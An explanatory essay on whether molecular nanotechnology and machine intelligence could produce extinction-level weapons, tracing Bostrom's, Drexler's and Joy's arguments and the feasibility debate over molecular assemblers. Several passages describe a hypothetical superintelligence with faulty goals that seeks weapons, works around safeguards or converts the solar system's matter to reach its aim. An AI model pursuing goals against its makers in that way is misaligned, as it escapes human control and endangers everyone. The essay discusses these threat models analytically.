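# Nanotechnology and Machine Intelligence as Sources of Extreme Weapons Risk

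## The basic ideas of existential risk, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence

Since the 1980s, some writers on human extinction have treated nanotechnology and machine intelligence as possible sources of weapons deadlier than any that exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, raised the idea in an interview with Ross Andersen that *The Atlantic* published in March 2012. When Andersen asked for some of the more futuristic or counterintuitive ways in which humanity might bring about its own extinction, Bostrom replied that the biggest existential risks relate to capabilities that people might develop, "perhaps later this century". Gizmodo's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* quotes him as saying that machine intelligence or advanced molecular nanotechnology "could lead to the development of certain kinds of ...". He did not specify in that answer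 which weapons he meant, and he went on to discuss synthetic biology as another source of risk.

Much depends on the terms. Bostrom used both "existential risk" and "molecular nanotechnology" in senses narrower than most readers of a magazine would suppose.

### Existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks along two lines. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a region or people, or the whole of humankind. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare. An endurable harm leaves people able to recover or to cope with the damage, while a terminal harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly. For a single person, Bostrom counted a lifetime prison sentence as terminal alongside death. The two lines give six boxes, which he filled with these examples:

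| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk belongs in the last box, global and terminal. Bostrom defines it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition matters for weapons because a war that left survivors would still qualify if civilisation never recovered. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also qualify, a case that Bostrom also raised in the *Atlantic* interview.

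Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as a global endurable risk rather than an existential one, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. Both would be horrible, and either could wipe out a persecuted people, but humanity could eventually recover. He judged that an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have had lasting enough effects to count as existential, but that a smaller one between India and Pakistan would not, though it might destroy the cities attacked. A new weapon is therefore a source of existential risk in this sense only if it can do more than kill on the scale of the twentieth century's wars.

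Bostrom used "risk" to mean a subjective probability, the best estimate people can make with the knowledge they have. When the first atomic bomb was tested, for example, some people feared that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Later knowledge showed this to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk, the first that humans had created, because those who carried it out could not rule out the disaster. In this sense, a technology can pose an existential risk while scientists still disagree about whether the technology is possible, and the risk shrinks or grows as they learn more.

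Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised his grid to include future generations in the scope of a risk. An existential risk was now one that would crush humanity over all, or almost all, of the generations to come. To explain why he set this class apart, he used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second also removes everyone who would have lived afterwards. Bostrom estimated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of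 normal length lie ahead.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to this way of ranking disasters. It argues that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so put historical violence on a planetary scale into a lesser class. This dispute is about which disasters deserve attention and the name "existential risk", and it leaves open whether any particular weapon would meet Bostrom's standard.

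### Nanotechnology as it exists and molecular nanotechnology

Nanotechnology today is an established field with products on sale. *About Nanotechnology*, from the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, defines it as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions of about 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Materials structured at this scale can be stronger than the same material in bulk, conduct heat or electricity better, react more readily or change colour. The Initiative's *Nanotechnology in Action* (2026) lists consumer electronics, textiles, sports, medicine and construction among the sectors that benefit. Regulators focus mostly on particles. Nanowerk's *What Is Nanotechnology?* reports that the European Commission's 2022 recommendation defines a nanomaterial as solid particles of which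 at least half, by number, meet set size criteria. Typical products are particles, coatings and the fine features of computer chips, none of which builds anything.

Bostrom's claim concerns a proposal that the American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized in the 1980s. *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of Drexler's 1986 book, contrasts two styles of technology. Bulk technology handles atoms in large groups. Flint-knappers use it, and so do chip makers, who slice silicon and project patterns onto its surface with light. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules individually and put each where the design requires it. A chip remains a product of bulk technology however small its features become, because the distinction depends on the degree of control over individual atoms.

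The term "nanotechnology" has caused confusion. Drexler used it as a synonym for "molecular technology". *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*, the glossary of the Foresight Institute, which he founded, has an entry for "nanotechnology" that only refers the reader to "molecular nanotechnology". Bostrom's 2002 paper also often uses "nanotechnology" to mean the molecular kind, and it does not concern the nanoparticles in products such as sunscreen and tennis rackets.

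Drexler's model for the new kind of machine was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins. A cell copies a stretch of its DNA into a strand of RNA. The ribosome moves along the strand and joins small molecules, called amino acids, into a chain in the order the RNA encodes. The chain then folds into a protein. A ribosome is thus a molecular machine that follows a program, but it works only with amino acids and can add a new one only at the end of the chain.

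An assembler would lift both restrictions by using a wide variety of small molecules and attaching them anywhere on the object under construction. Drexler illustrated the difficulty with a lumpy molecule that has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist can seldom replace one particular hydrogen atom by stirring in a reagent, because the reagent meets the surface at random. An assembler would grip the large molecule and bring the small one up against the right spot, so that the bond forms only there. It would repeat this step until the object was complete. Chemistry in which a mechanical device determines where and when each reaction happens is called mechanosynthesis.

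Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compare the device to an industrial robot and describe an arm that Drexler designed on paper. It is 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres across, and has 49 parts and about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, controls or power supply. By Drexler's calculation, it might misplace a molecule as rarely as once in 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Like the ribosome, it needs a detailed sequence of instructions. These could come from an onboard computer or from outside, for example as sound waves that every arm in a chamber receives at once. Freitas and Merkle also correct the common exaggeration that assemblers could build anything. Drexler concedes in his notes that they could not build everything that could exist, although a heading in his book reads "Universal Assemblers".

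Bostrom's definition of "advanced nanotechnology" in 2002 follows the same lines. He meant a fairly general assembler, able to build many kinds of three-dimensional structure, rigid parts included, with every atom in its place. Such a machine needs three inputs:

- a design file, which specifies the product and the steps of its construction;
- feedstock, the simple chemicals that supply the atoms;
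- energy.

The design file makes the machine general-purpose. In the Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology*, an illustrative story, a workshop sets aside its orders for video wallpaper and diamond baseballs when an earthquake strikes. The Red Cross sends the software for emergency equipment, and the workshop makes the equipment in the same production pools it would have used for the baseballs. A file could also come from an existing object. Drexler imagined a "disassembler" that would take an object apart a few atoms at a time and record its structure so that assemblers could make copies.

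A single assembler, adding a few atoms at a time, would produce almost nothing visible. Molecular manufacturing, or atomically precise manufacturing, is production by such machines on a useful scale, so it needs vast numbers of them. Drexler proposed that assemblers could build more assemblers. A machine that copies itself is called a replicator. In Drexler's version, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, most of the interior would hold a memory tape with instructions for every part except the tape itself, which a separate machine would copy. Pores at one end would let in fuel and raw material, and computer-controlled arms would do the building. Drexler estimated that a mechanical computer with a billion bytes of storage could fit in a box a micrometre wide, about the size of a bacterium.

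An assembler would not necessarily be able to copy itself, or to survive outdoors if it could. The Foresight Institute's glossary defines a "limited assembler" as one that makes only certain products, and Freitas and Merkle mention a design of their own that could copy itself only in a very specialised environment. The dangerous replicators Bostrom wrote about would instead feed on dirt or other organic matter and multiply in the open. All of these machines are proposals, and their feasibility is disputed.

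### Machine intelligence and superintelligence

"Machine intelligence" is Bostrom's older term for artificial intelligence (AI), and it covers everything from existing software to hypothetical systems at or above the human level. Superintelligence, at the upper end of that range, is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. A program that beats every human at one game is not superintelligent, because it excels in only one field. In 2002 Bostrom considered two ways to build a superintelligence: AI proper, and "uploading", in which a computer reproduces the processes of a particular human brain and carries on that person's mind.

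The related term "artificial general intelligence" usually means a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. The term appears early in this literature. An essay on nanotechnology and international security in the Foresight Institute's archives describes "advanced artificial general intelligence" and assembler-based nanotechnology as technologies that might arrive in the first decades of the twenty-first century.

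AI has advanced a long way since Bostrom's paper. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2023), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that AI had surpassed human players at poker and Go and had entered medicine, finance and transport. The leading systems of late 2026 are more general than those game players. A single model can write software, work on mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer. Superintelligence in the full sense remains hypothetical.

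### Three ways a technology can bear on weapons

Bostrom's remark that a technology "could lead to" weapons does not specify the technology's role. The technology can be the weapon, design or make weapons, or decide when to use them.

A replicator that consumed living matter would itself be a weapon. Whoever released it would need no missile or warhead, because it would do harm by feeding and multiplying. The nearest counterpart in machine intelligence is software that attacks other computers. In both cases, the danger depends on what the replicator or software can do once released and on whether anyone can stop it.

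A molecular factory might make familiar kinds of drones, missiles or armour, and its military importance would then lie in their number, cost and materials. Drexler's modest early example was a diamond fibre with more than fifty times the strength of the same weight of aluminium, which he expected aerospace companies to buy by the ton. Machine intelligence could contribute to design through what the Foresight Institute's glossary calls "automated engineering", in which a computer system turns a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help. Machine intelligence could therefore supply the designs that an assembler needs, and the assembler could build them. Either technology could also develop without the other. An AI system could help somebody design or produce an existing kind of weapon using existing laboratories and factories.

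Of the two technologies, only machine intelligence could itself decide to use a weapon, because an assembler just follows instructions. Governments have held international discussions on lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2014, according to UNIDIR. The World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) reports that the US Department of Defense's CODE programme aimed to develop teams of aircraft that could carry out every step of a strike, from finding the target to assessing the damage, when enemy jamming had cut them off from human commanders. Such aircraft would still serve the purpose of the commander who delegated the decision to them. But a superintelligence with badly chosen goals, which Bostrom listed in 2002 among the possible causes of extinction, would act for a purpose no human intended and might seek out weapons to achieve it.

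## Why Bostrom and others put the two technologies in one class

Writers were pairing the two technologies well before Bostrom did. The eleventh chapter of Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, "Engines of Destruction", opens by saying that replicating assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Drexler gave the same reason for both threats. Living things fall far short of what physics allows, and machines were evolving faster than people and seemed likely to surpass them within a few decades. On this view, replicators could surpass bacteria in roughly the same way that thinking machines could surpass brains.

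Drexler also considered what governments would do with such machines. In 1986 he called both technologies "engines of power" for states, and he wrote that AI could design weapons, plan strategy and fight. Bostrom put much less emphasis on AI as a source of military strength in his later papers.

The two technologies might also speed each other up. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who wrote the book's foreword, imagined assemblers joining trillions of tiny processors into intelligent machines. Drexler thought that automated engineering might in turn hasten the development of complex molecular devices, such as machines for repairing cells. Drexler (2018) recalled in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk about advanced AI, that Minsky had chaired his doctoral committee.

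### From Joy's essay to Bostrom's papers

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide public in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). He traced his alarm to a meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. He put genetic engineering in the same class and spoke of "robotics" where Bostrom would speak of machine intelligence. According to The Register (2000), his main concern was destructive self-replication, and he thought these technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. Individuals and small groups could use them because they would require only knowledge, rather than the large facilities and rare materials that the earlier weapons required. When *Wired* looked back at the essay in 2008, none of the three technologies had reached the level that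 Joy's scenario needed.

Bostrom drew on both writers in *Existential Risks*. Part of that 2002 paper lists what Bostrom called "bangs", relatively sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that end Earth-originating intelligent life. He ranked them roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and he offered the order as a basis for discussion. The first six were:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology;
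2. nuclear holocaust;
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity unknowingly lives;
4. badly programmed superintelligence;
5. a genetically engineered biological agent;
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or gray goo.

Bostrom ranked replicators, which nobody had built, above the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia because of how thoroughly each would kill and how hard each would be to control. He thought that a single malicious person might destroy the biosphere by releasing replicators, that an effective defence would be harder to build than the replicators, and that regulators would struggle to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. He questioned whether even an all-out nuclear war would exterminate humankind. He kept it near the top of his ranking because nobody could be sure that it would not, because its effects on the climate were poorly understood,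 and because future arms races might produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did. He gave neither nanotechnology nor superintelligence a separate probability, although he thought it misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent.

In the entry for superintelligence, by contrast, the disaster starts with a mistake in the system's goals. The entry has no attacker and does not mention weapons. In Bostrom's example, the makers ask the system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The scenario assumes that the system's intellectual advantage gives it the power to do this.

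Bostrom treated the two technologies separately in *The Future of Humanity*, a handbook chapter published in 2009. He wrote that molecular nanotechnology might make possible weapons systems that would "dwarf both thermonuclear bombs and biowarfare agents in destructiveness". In the next sentence, he wrote that the actions of superintelligent machines could determine humanity's future and whether it would have one. Only the sentence about nanotechnology mentions weapons. His remark to *The Atlantic* three years later, that either technology could lead to new weapons systems, therefore combines two claims he had made separately in print. The combined claim is closer to Drexler's 1986 chapter than to Bostrom's own papers.

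By 2013 the class was broader and less clearly defined. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom linked most of the biggest existential risks to breakthroughs that might radically expand people's ability to manipulate the external world or their own biology. His examples were advanced forms of biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He conceded that the scenarios were rather speculative and that no rigorous method could give them precise probabilities. The common feature of the three technologies in that passage is power over the world, a much looser link than a shared route to weapons.

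Drexler, Joy and Bostrom did not reach their views independently, so their agreement is weaker support for those views than it may seem. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom cites Drexler's book and Joy's essay and acknowledges discussions with Joy. He cites only Drexler's book for the sentence about weapons that would dwarf nuclear bombs. He had presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001.

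### The argument in six premises

None of the three set the argument out as a list, but it can be reconstructed from six premises.

1. **The technology is feasible.** All three writers assumed this of both technologies. Drexler defended it for nanotechnology with a point about evidence. Engineers can show that a thing is possible by designing well inside the known limits, whereas no number of failed experiments can prove it impossible everywhere and forever. That is fair, but a design on paper is still short of a working machine. Bostrom's own wording softened over time. In 2002 he wrote that mature nanotechnology "will enable" destructive replicators, and in 2009 only that it "might" make such weapons possible. As for AI, he expected superintelligence to follow swiftly once machines matched the human mind in general reasoning. Drexler wrote in 2006 that revolutionary advances in machine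 intelligence were still waiting for new ideas, which is no longer a fair description of the field.

2. **It needs no rare material or large plant.** Bostrom claimed this of nanotechnology, citing Drexler, and Joy claimed it of robotics too. It fits AI badly. Developers train the leading systems in large data centres full of high-end chips, which governments could track somewhat as they track fissile material. A trained system, however, is a set of files. Whoever steals the files avoids the cost of training, though not the cost of the chips needed to run them.

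3. **It copies itself or its products cheaply.** The writers claimed this of both. Replicators copy themselves by definition, and in an appendix to the 2002 paper Bostrom wrote that machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly wherever resources were available. Drexler's view of nanotechnology changed on this point. In his 2006 preface he wrote that nobody needs to build tiny self-replicating machines, because a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient. He expected a factory weighing 10 kilograms to make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less, with raw materials as the main cost. The danger would then come from what the factory produced.

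4. **Attack is easier than defence, at least for a time.** This was a claim about nanotechnology. Bostrom thought a destructive replicator "considerably easier to develop" than an active shield, which would have to work across the whole globe. Yet the same paper lists how much harder the shield would be among the questions that anyone estimating the risk must guess at. He made no matching claim about AI. His superintelligence would win, if it did, because it was cleverer than its opponents, and he expected a well-made one to help with defence.

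5. **Rivals will race.** For nanotechnology, Bostrom relied on an argument by Mark Gubrud that molecular manufacturing would make both arms races and first strikes more tempting than nuclear weapons had. Drexler's phrase "engines of power" supplies a motive in both cases. The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, later stated the premise directly for AI. He argued that people should not build such machines until they can show them to be stable and obedient, but he expected the power on offer, and the logic of arms races, to overwhelm that restraint.

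6. **One failure can be final.** Bostrom applied this to both. With replicators that multiply in the open, a single breach of a ban could be enough. With superintelligence, he was worried about a mistake in the first one. In 2013 he gave the general reason: people usually watch what goes wrong, limit the damage and improve their precautions, and they cannot do that after a disaster that leaves no one to learn from it.

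The argument rests largely on the combination of easy access and weak defence. Bostrom illustrated this in 2013 with an urn from which humanity keeps drawing inventions. A black ball represents an invention that is easy to make, causes extremely widespread harm and allows no effective defence. He wrote that nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had not required fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. He argued that civilisation cannot last if nobody can keep such an invention from the public, because somebody in a large enough population will use it.

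The chance that someone uses the weapon depends heavily on how many people have it. Suppose that *N* people have it and that each has a probability *p* of using it in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them uses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, this is about 63 per cent a year for a million people and about one in 100,000 for ten. The figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows *p* and people do influence one another, but they explain why Joy and Bostrom cared so much about whether a weapon requires rare materials and large plants, since such requirements keep *N* small.

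The premises about racing and finality depend more on history, and there is little of it to go on. Bostrom pointed out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and that it happened anyway. A reply to Joy, *The Invisible Future*, describes the nuclear debate as less simple than Joy did. Albert Einstein, in his 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, called for government "watchfulness" about nuclear technology, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb's scientific development, warned of its dangers after the war, yet neither man opposed technology. The case can support either side, because warnings from eminent scientists did not prevent the arms race, but the race has so far not led to the war that many expected. The finality premise assumes that no smaller accident would give a useful warning first. A replicator that spread only a little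 way, or a modest AI system that pursued the wrong goal, might teach people enough to prevent the worse case. Bostrom himself allowed that a major catastrophe short of extinction might one day prompt people to act.

Different disasters depend on different premises, so a flaw in one premise would not rule out every danger. A lone attacker needs a technology that is feasible, accessible and hard to defend against, and could be a danger even if no governments are in an arms race. Two states in an arms race can afford rare materials and enormous plants, so easy access hardly matters. Bostrom warned that a nanotechnological arms race would remain a danger even if defences against a limited attack arrived in time. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could be dangerous without a malicious user or a race. That danger depends on a premise missing from the list, which is that the designers may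 fail to give the system the goals they intended and that it will then be powerful enough to act on the goals it has.

### Comparison with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens

The same six tests can be put to two kinds of weapon that are more familiar.

| Premise | Molecular nanotechnology | Machine intelligence | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Disputed | Yes, but superintelligence is hypothetical | Yes, since 1945 | Yes, but an extinction-level one is hypothetical |
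| No rare material or large plant | Claimed | Doubtful for training, less so for a stolen copy | No | Largely yes |
| Cheap copying | Claimed | Yes | No | Yes, in living hosts |
| Attack easier than defence | Claimed | Unclear | Yes, for a large missile attack | Varies with vaccines and treatment |
| Rivals race | Predicted | Predicted | Yes | Some states have had programmes |
| One failure can be final | Claimed | Claimed | Not one bomb, perhaps an all-out war | Possible but unproven |

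Nuclear weapons differ from the new technologies mainly in that they cannot copy themselves and a small group cannot produce the fissile material for them in a workshop. Fissile material is only relatively scarce, though. Bostrom noted in 2002 that the world's plutonium had grown to about two thousand tons, about ten times as much as remained in warheads.

Engineered pathogens fit the argument much better. Bostrom's example was a form of mousepox that Australian researchers produced by accident while trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, but it does not affect humans. Bostrom was troubled by how quickly the work appeared in the open literature, and he doubted that open research programmes in biotechnology or nanotechnology could contain dangerous findings. He still ranked an engineered pathogen fifth, below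 superintelligence. He did not explain why he ranked it lower, but he expected genetic medicine to bring better cures and vaccines, and he thought that nanomedicine might eventually remove the concern.

By these tests, a destructive replicator and a pathogen have more in common with each other than either has with an AI system. Replicators and pathogens would both multiply in the environment and harm whatever they fed on or infected, and neither would need a large factory once someone had made the first one. This helps to explain why writers often group biotechnology with nanotechnology and AI, as Joy did, and as Bostrom did in 2009 and 2013.

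### How far the analogy goes

Nanotechnology and AI are most alike in how easily they could be copied. The first working assembler or superintelligence would take enormous effort to build, but the next would take very little. If anything, AI would be easier to copy, since a program needs only a suitable computer, while a replicator must gather material and energy for every copy. With either technology, a single leak could undo years of careful control.

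Another similarity is speed. Drexler asked in 1986 what people would do when AI systems could think faster than humans, and he later estimated that a desktop factory could produce its own weight in hours. Bostrom wrote that an uploaded human mind might live through a subjective year in an hour on fast enough hardware. A country with both technologies could shorten the time needed both to design a weapon and to manufacture it, which would give its rivals less time to notice and respond.

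Nanotechnology also allows design-ahead, the practice of designing products for a machine that does not exist yet. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined that plans for dangerous replicators might already be on the internet when a laboratory built the first assembler. The assembler could then make weapons from these previously harmless files with little further work. AI has a rough counterpart, because programmers can write software, including harmful software, before any system can run it well. AI could also do much of the design work for nanotechnology, which is perhaps the best reason to consider the two together.

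The analogy is limited because an AI system may be an agent, meaning that it chooses actions to reach a goal and can change its approach when one fails. A replicator cannot do this, and the difference affects how well safeguards would work. Bostrom ranked gray goo well below deliberate misuse because he thought responsible engineers could prevent the accident. They could avoid self-replication altogether, keep the machines in sealed environments, make them depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. He feared that military use might weaken such precautions, but the machines themselves would not look for a way around them, as a superintelligence with faulty goals might.

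Bostrom's rankings reflect the difference. He puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first on his list and accidental misuse sixth. His extinction scenario for superintelligence is an accident, and he discusses deliberate misuse elsewhere in the paper, among the "shrieks", which are futures where an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow range of what is possible and desirable. For example, a small group that controlled the first superintelligence might choose its goals and set up a repressive world government.

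The machine in Bostrom's extinction scenario is far more intelligent than its opponents, and he did not say what weapons, if any, it would use. His concern about AI did not depend on armies of robots. In a note to the 2002 paper, he judged it extremely unlikely that human-made robots of roughly human ability would exterminate people in a conventional war.

People disagree about whether advanced AI must be an agent, and Drexler doubts that it must. In his 2018 talk, he argued that early discussions had to extrapolate from ideas about human thinking because the AI of the time was so rudimentary. He wanted people to reason from the systems engineers have since built, and he pictured advanced AI as a range of services that perform particular tasks, with no single mind behind them. If he is right, AI is more like nanotechnology than Bostrom's fourth entry suggests, and the main dangers of both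 are misuse and races between states to acquire them. If Bostrom is right, AI also poses a danger that has no equivalent in an assembler, and that danger would remain even if governments dealt with every terrorist and rival.

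## Whether molecular manufacturing can be built

Bostrom's warnings about nanotechnology assume that somebody can build molecular machines. Drexler published his first technical argument for them in 1981, but the design he proposed later changed. *Engines of Creation* described tiny, mobile assemblers. By 2003 he was defending the nanofactory, a box in which molecular machines stay in fixed positions and pass parts along, as machines do in an ordinary factory. Critics have mostly attacked the assemblers while Drexler has mostly defended the nanofactory, so they have often been arguing about different designs.

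### Drexler's case

Living cells already contain molecular machines such as the ribosome, which shows that such machines can exist. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed that people who could design proteins would have a path to devices built "to complex atomic specifications". The designed proteins would fold into new machines that could hold reactive molecules precisely in place. In a 1988 perspective, Drexler noted that researchers had made more progress in designing new proteins than in predicting the shapes of natural ones. Designers can choose sequences that fold reliably instead of having to work with those that evolution produced.

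Cells are weaker evidence for how well such machines could perform. A bacterial ribosome joins roughly 10 to 20 amino acids a second and gets about one in every thousand to ten thousand wrong. Drexler's factories would have to be tens of thousands of times faster and far more accurate, and would work without water.

The next step in Drexler's argument is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine guides each reaction. He called this "machine-phase" chemistry in an exchange of letters in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He argued that the machine would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. It would also speed up the right reaction by holding the two molecules in the best orientation while their natural vibration knocked them together more than a trillion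 times a second. For well-chosen molecules, he expected millions of steps a second, as reliable as the switching in a computer.

Heat is the obvious difficulty, because everything at the molecular scale jiggles. Standard statistical physics gives the typical distance that a part strays in one direction as

σ = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *k*<sub>s</sub>)

where *T* is the absolute temperature, *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *k*<sub>s</sub> is the stiffness of whatever holds the part. Suppose that an arm at room temperature has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. It typically strays 0.02 nanometres, and the chance of finding it off target by the length of a carbon–carbon bond (about 0.15 nanometres) is less than one in a trillion. With a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, it strays 0.2 nanometres and is off by a bond length nearly half the time. This is why Drexler wanted stiff,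 diamond-like parts.

*Nanosystems*, the 1992 book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, sets out what machines with such parts might do. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by a grant-making organisation, lists the main claims:

- machines would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres;
- each device would carry out more than a million operations a second;
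- a factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours;
- production systems could double their own capacity in the same time.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. One device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to assemble it. To finish in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> devices working at once. Nobody could make that many one by one, so the proposal depends on molecular machines making more molecular machines.

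Drexler planned to reach this point in stages, which he described in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). The first machine would be a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules that worked in liquid. Its light-controlled head would move in steps of about a nanometre and uncover chosen sites on a surface so that building blocks drifting in the liquid could attach there. Drexler accepted that such a printer would be too soft to position small molecules accurately. It would instead build stiffer machines, and those would build others that depended less and less on liquid, until a dry factory was possible.

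### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he raised two objections to assemblers. The first, the "fat fingers" problem, was that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and a machine that controlled each of them would need more fingers than could fit into the space. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that the fingers would themselves consist of atoms, so an atom they held might bond to them and fail to release.

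Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that none of his proposals had included such fingers. A machine would hold a reactive molecule by one end, and the molecule's existing bonds would keep its atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes also work without such fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would replace damaged ones. He wrote that enzymes work only in water and cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. In his view, a machine that relied on them would be little more than another form of life, with the same weaknesses. If Drexler had in mind an alternative that worked without water, Smalley argued, he would have to describe a kind of chemistry that chemists had not found in centuries.

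Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or living cells. Computers would control it, conveyors would carry the parts, and backup machines would take over from machines that failed. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes from reactive molecules in liquids and gases, and argued that controlling the molecules' positions would extend the range of things they could make.

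In his last letter, Smalley argued that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, just as nobody can make two people fall in love by pushing them together. He suspected that only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He also complained that Drexler had frightened children with stories of self-replicating robots.

Drexler had the better of the argument about whether assemblers would need "fingers" to manipulate individual atoms. The Foresight Institute presented Smalley's remarks about enzymes as a concession. They were a narrow one, because Smalley allowed only for tools that work in water. When Smalley asked where the enzymes would come from, Drexler answered that his factory did not need any.

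Neither Drexler nor Smalley settled how many reactions would work in a dry machine. Chemists can grow diamond from a gas, but this does not prove that a mechanical arm can build it piece by piece. Drexler referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the evidence, and Smalley offered no calculation showing that the reactions must fail. Both restated their positions, and only experiments could take the question further.

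### What the reviews concluded

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering dismissed the idea in 2004. According to Open Philanthropy, they found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that such machines were possible, and no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or in industry. But only two pages of their report deal with the subject, and those pages cite little beyond Drexler's exchange with Smalley, one paper Drexler co-wrote, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides.

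At Congress's request, the US National Research Council examined the question more closely in its review of the government's nanotechnology programme. The review's chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) neither endorsed nor rejected Drexler's designs. The committee agreed that his arguments used accepted science, but found them hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the speed, error rate, energy efficiency and range of reactions of such systems could not be "reliably predicted at this time". It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Engineers have since built the rockets but not the elevators, so the comparison could be read as favourable or unfavourable to Drexler.

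The committee also described evidence that weakens Smalley's claim about water. Enzymes can work at temperatures and pressures well outside the normal range for life, and the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. This suggests that machines based on biology could work in a wider range of conditions than Smalley allowed, but it does not show that anyone can use them to build a diamond-like factory.

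In 2015, Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing can be built, and no generally accepted proof or refutation. It interviewed only five people, most of whom thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. One of the five was Drexler, with whom the reviewer had previously worked at Oxford. The review did not try to judge the technical arguments itself.

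Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who manipulates atoms in his research, was the most useful sceptic of the five. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he judged the technology probably feasible for a fairly narrow set of materials, with silicon more promising than diamond. He thought that, on an optimistic view, researchers might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, but by a method that nobody could scale up. He expected general-purpose factories to take much longer.

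### Placing atoms with a microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip very close to a surface and measures the electric current that crosses the gap. Researchers have used such tips to move single atoms for more than three decades. IBM scientists spelled out the company's name in atoms, and by 2004 scientists connected with an Australian quantum computing project had inserted single phosphorus atoms into silicon at chosen sites. In most of this work, though, the atoms slid across a surface or an electric current drove the reaction, whereas molecular manufacturing would use an arm that builds by pressing molecules together. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) still described the field as at an early stage and much of its literature as old and speculative.

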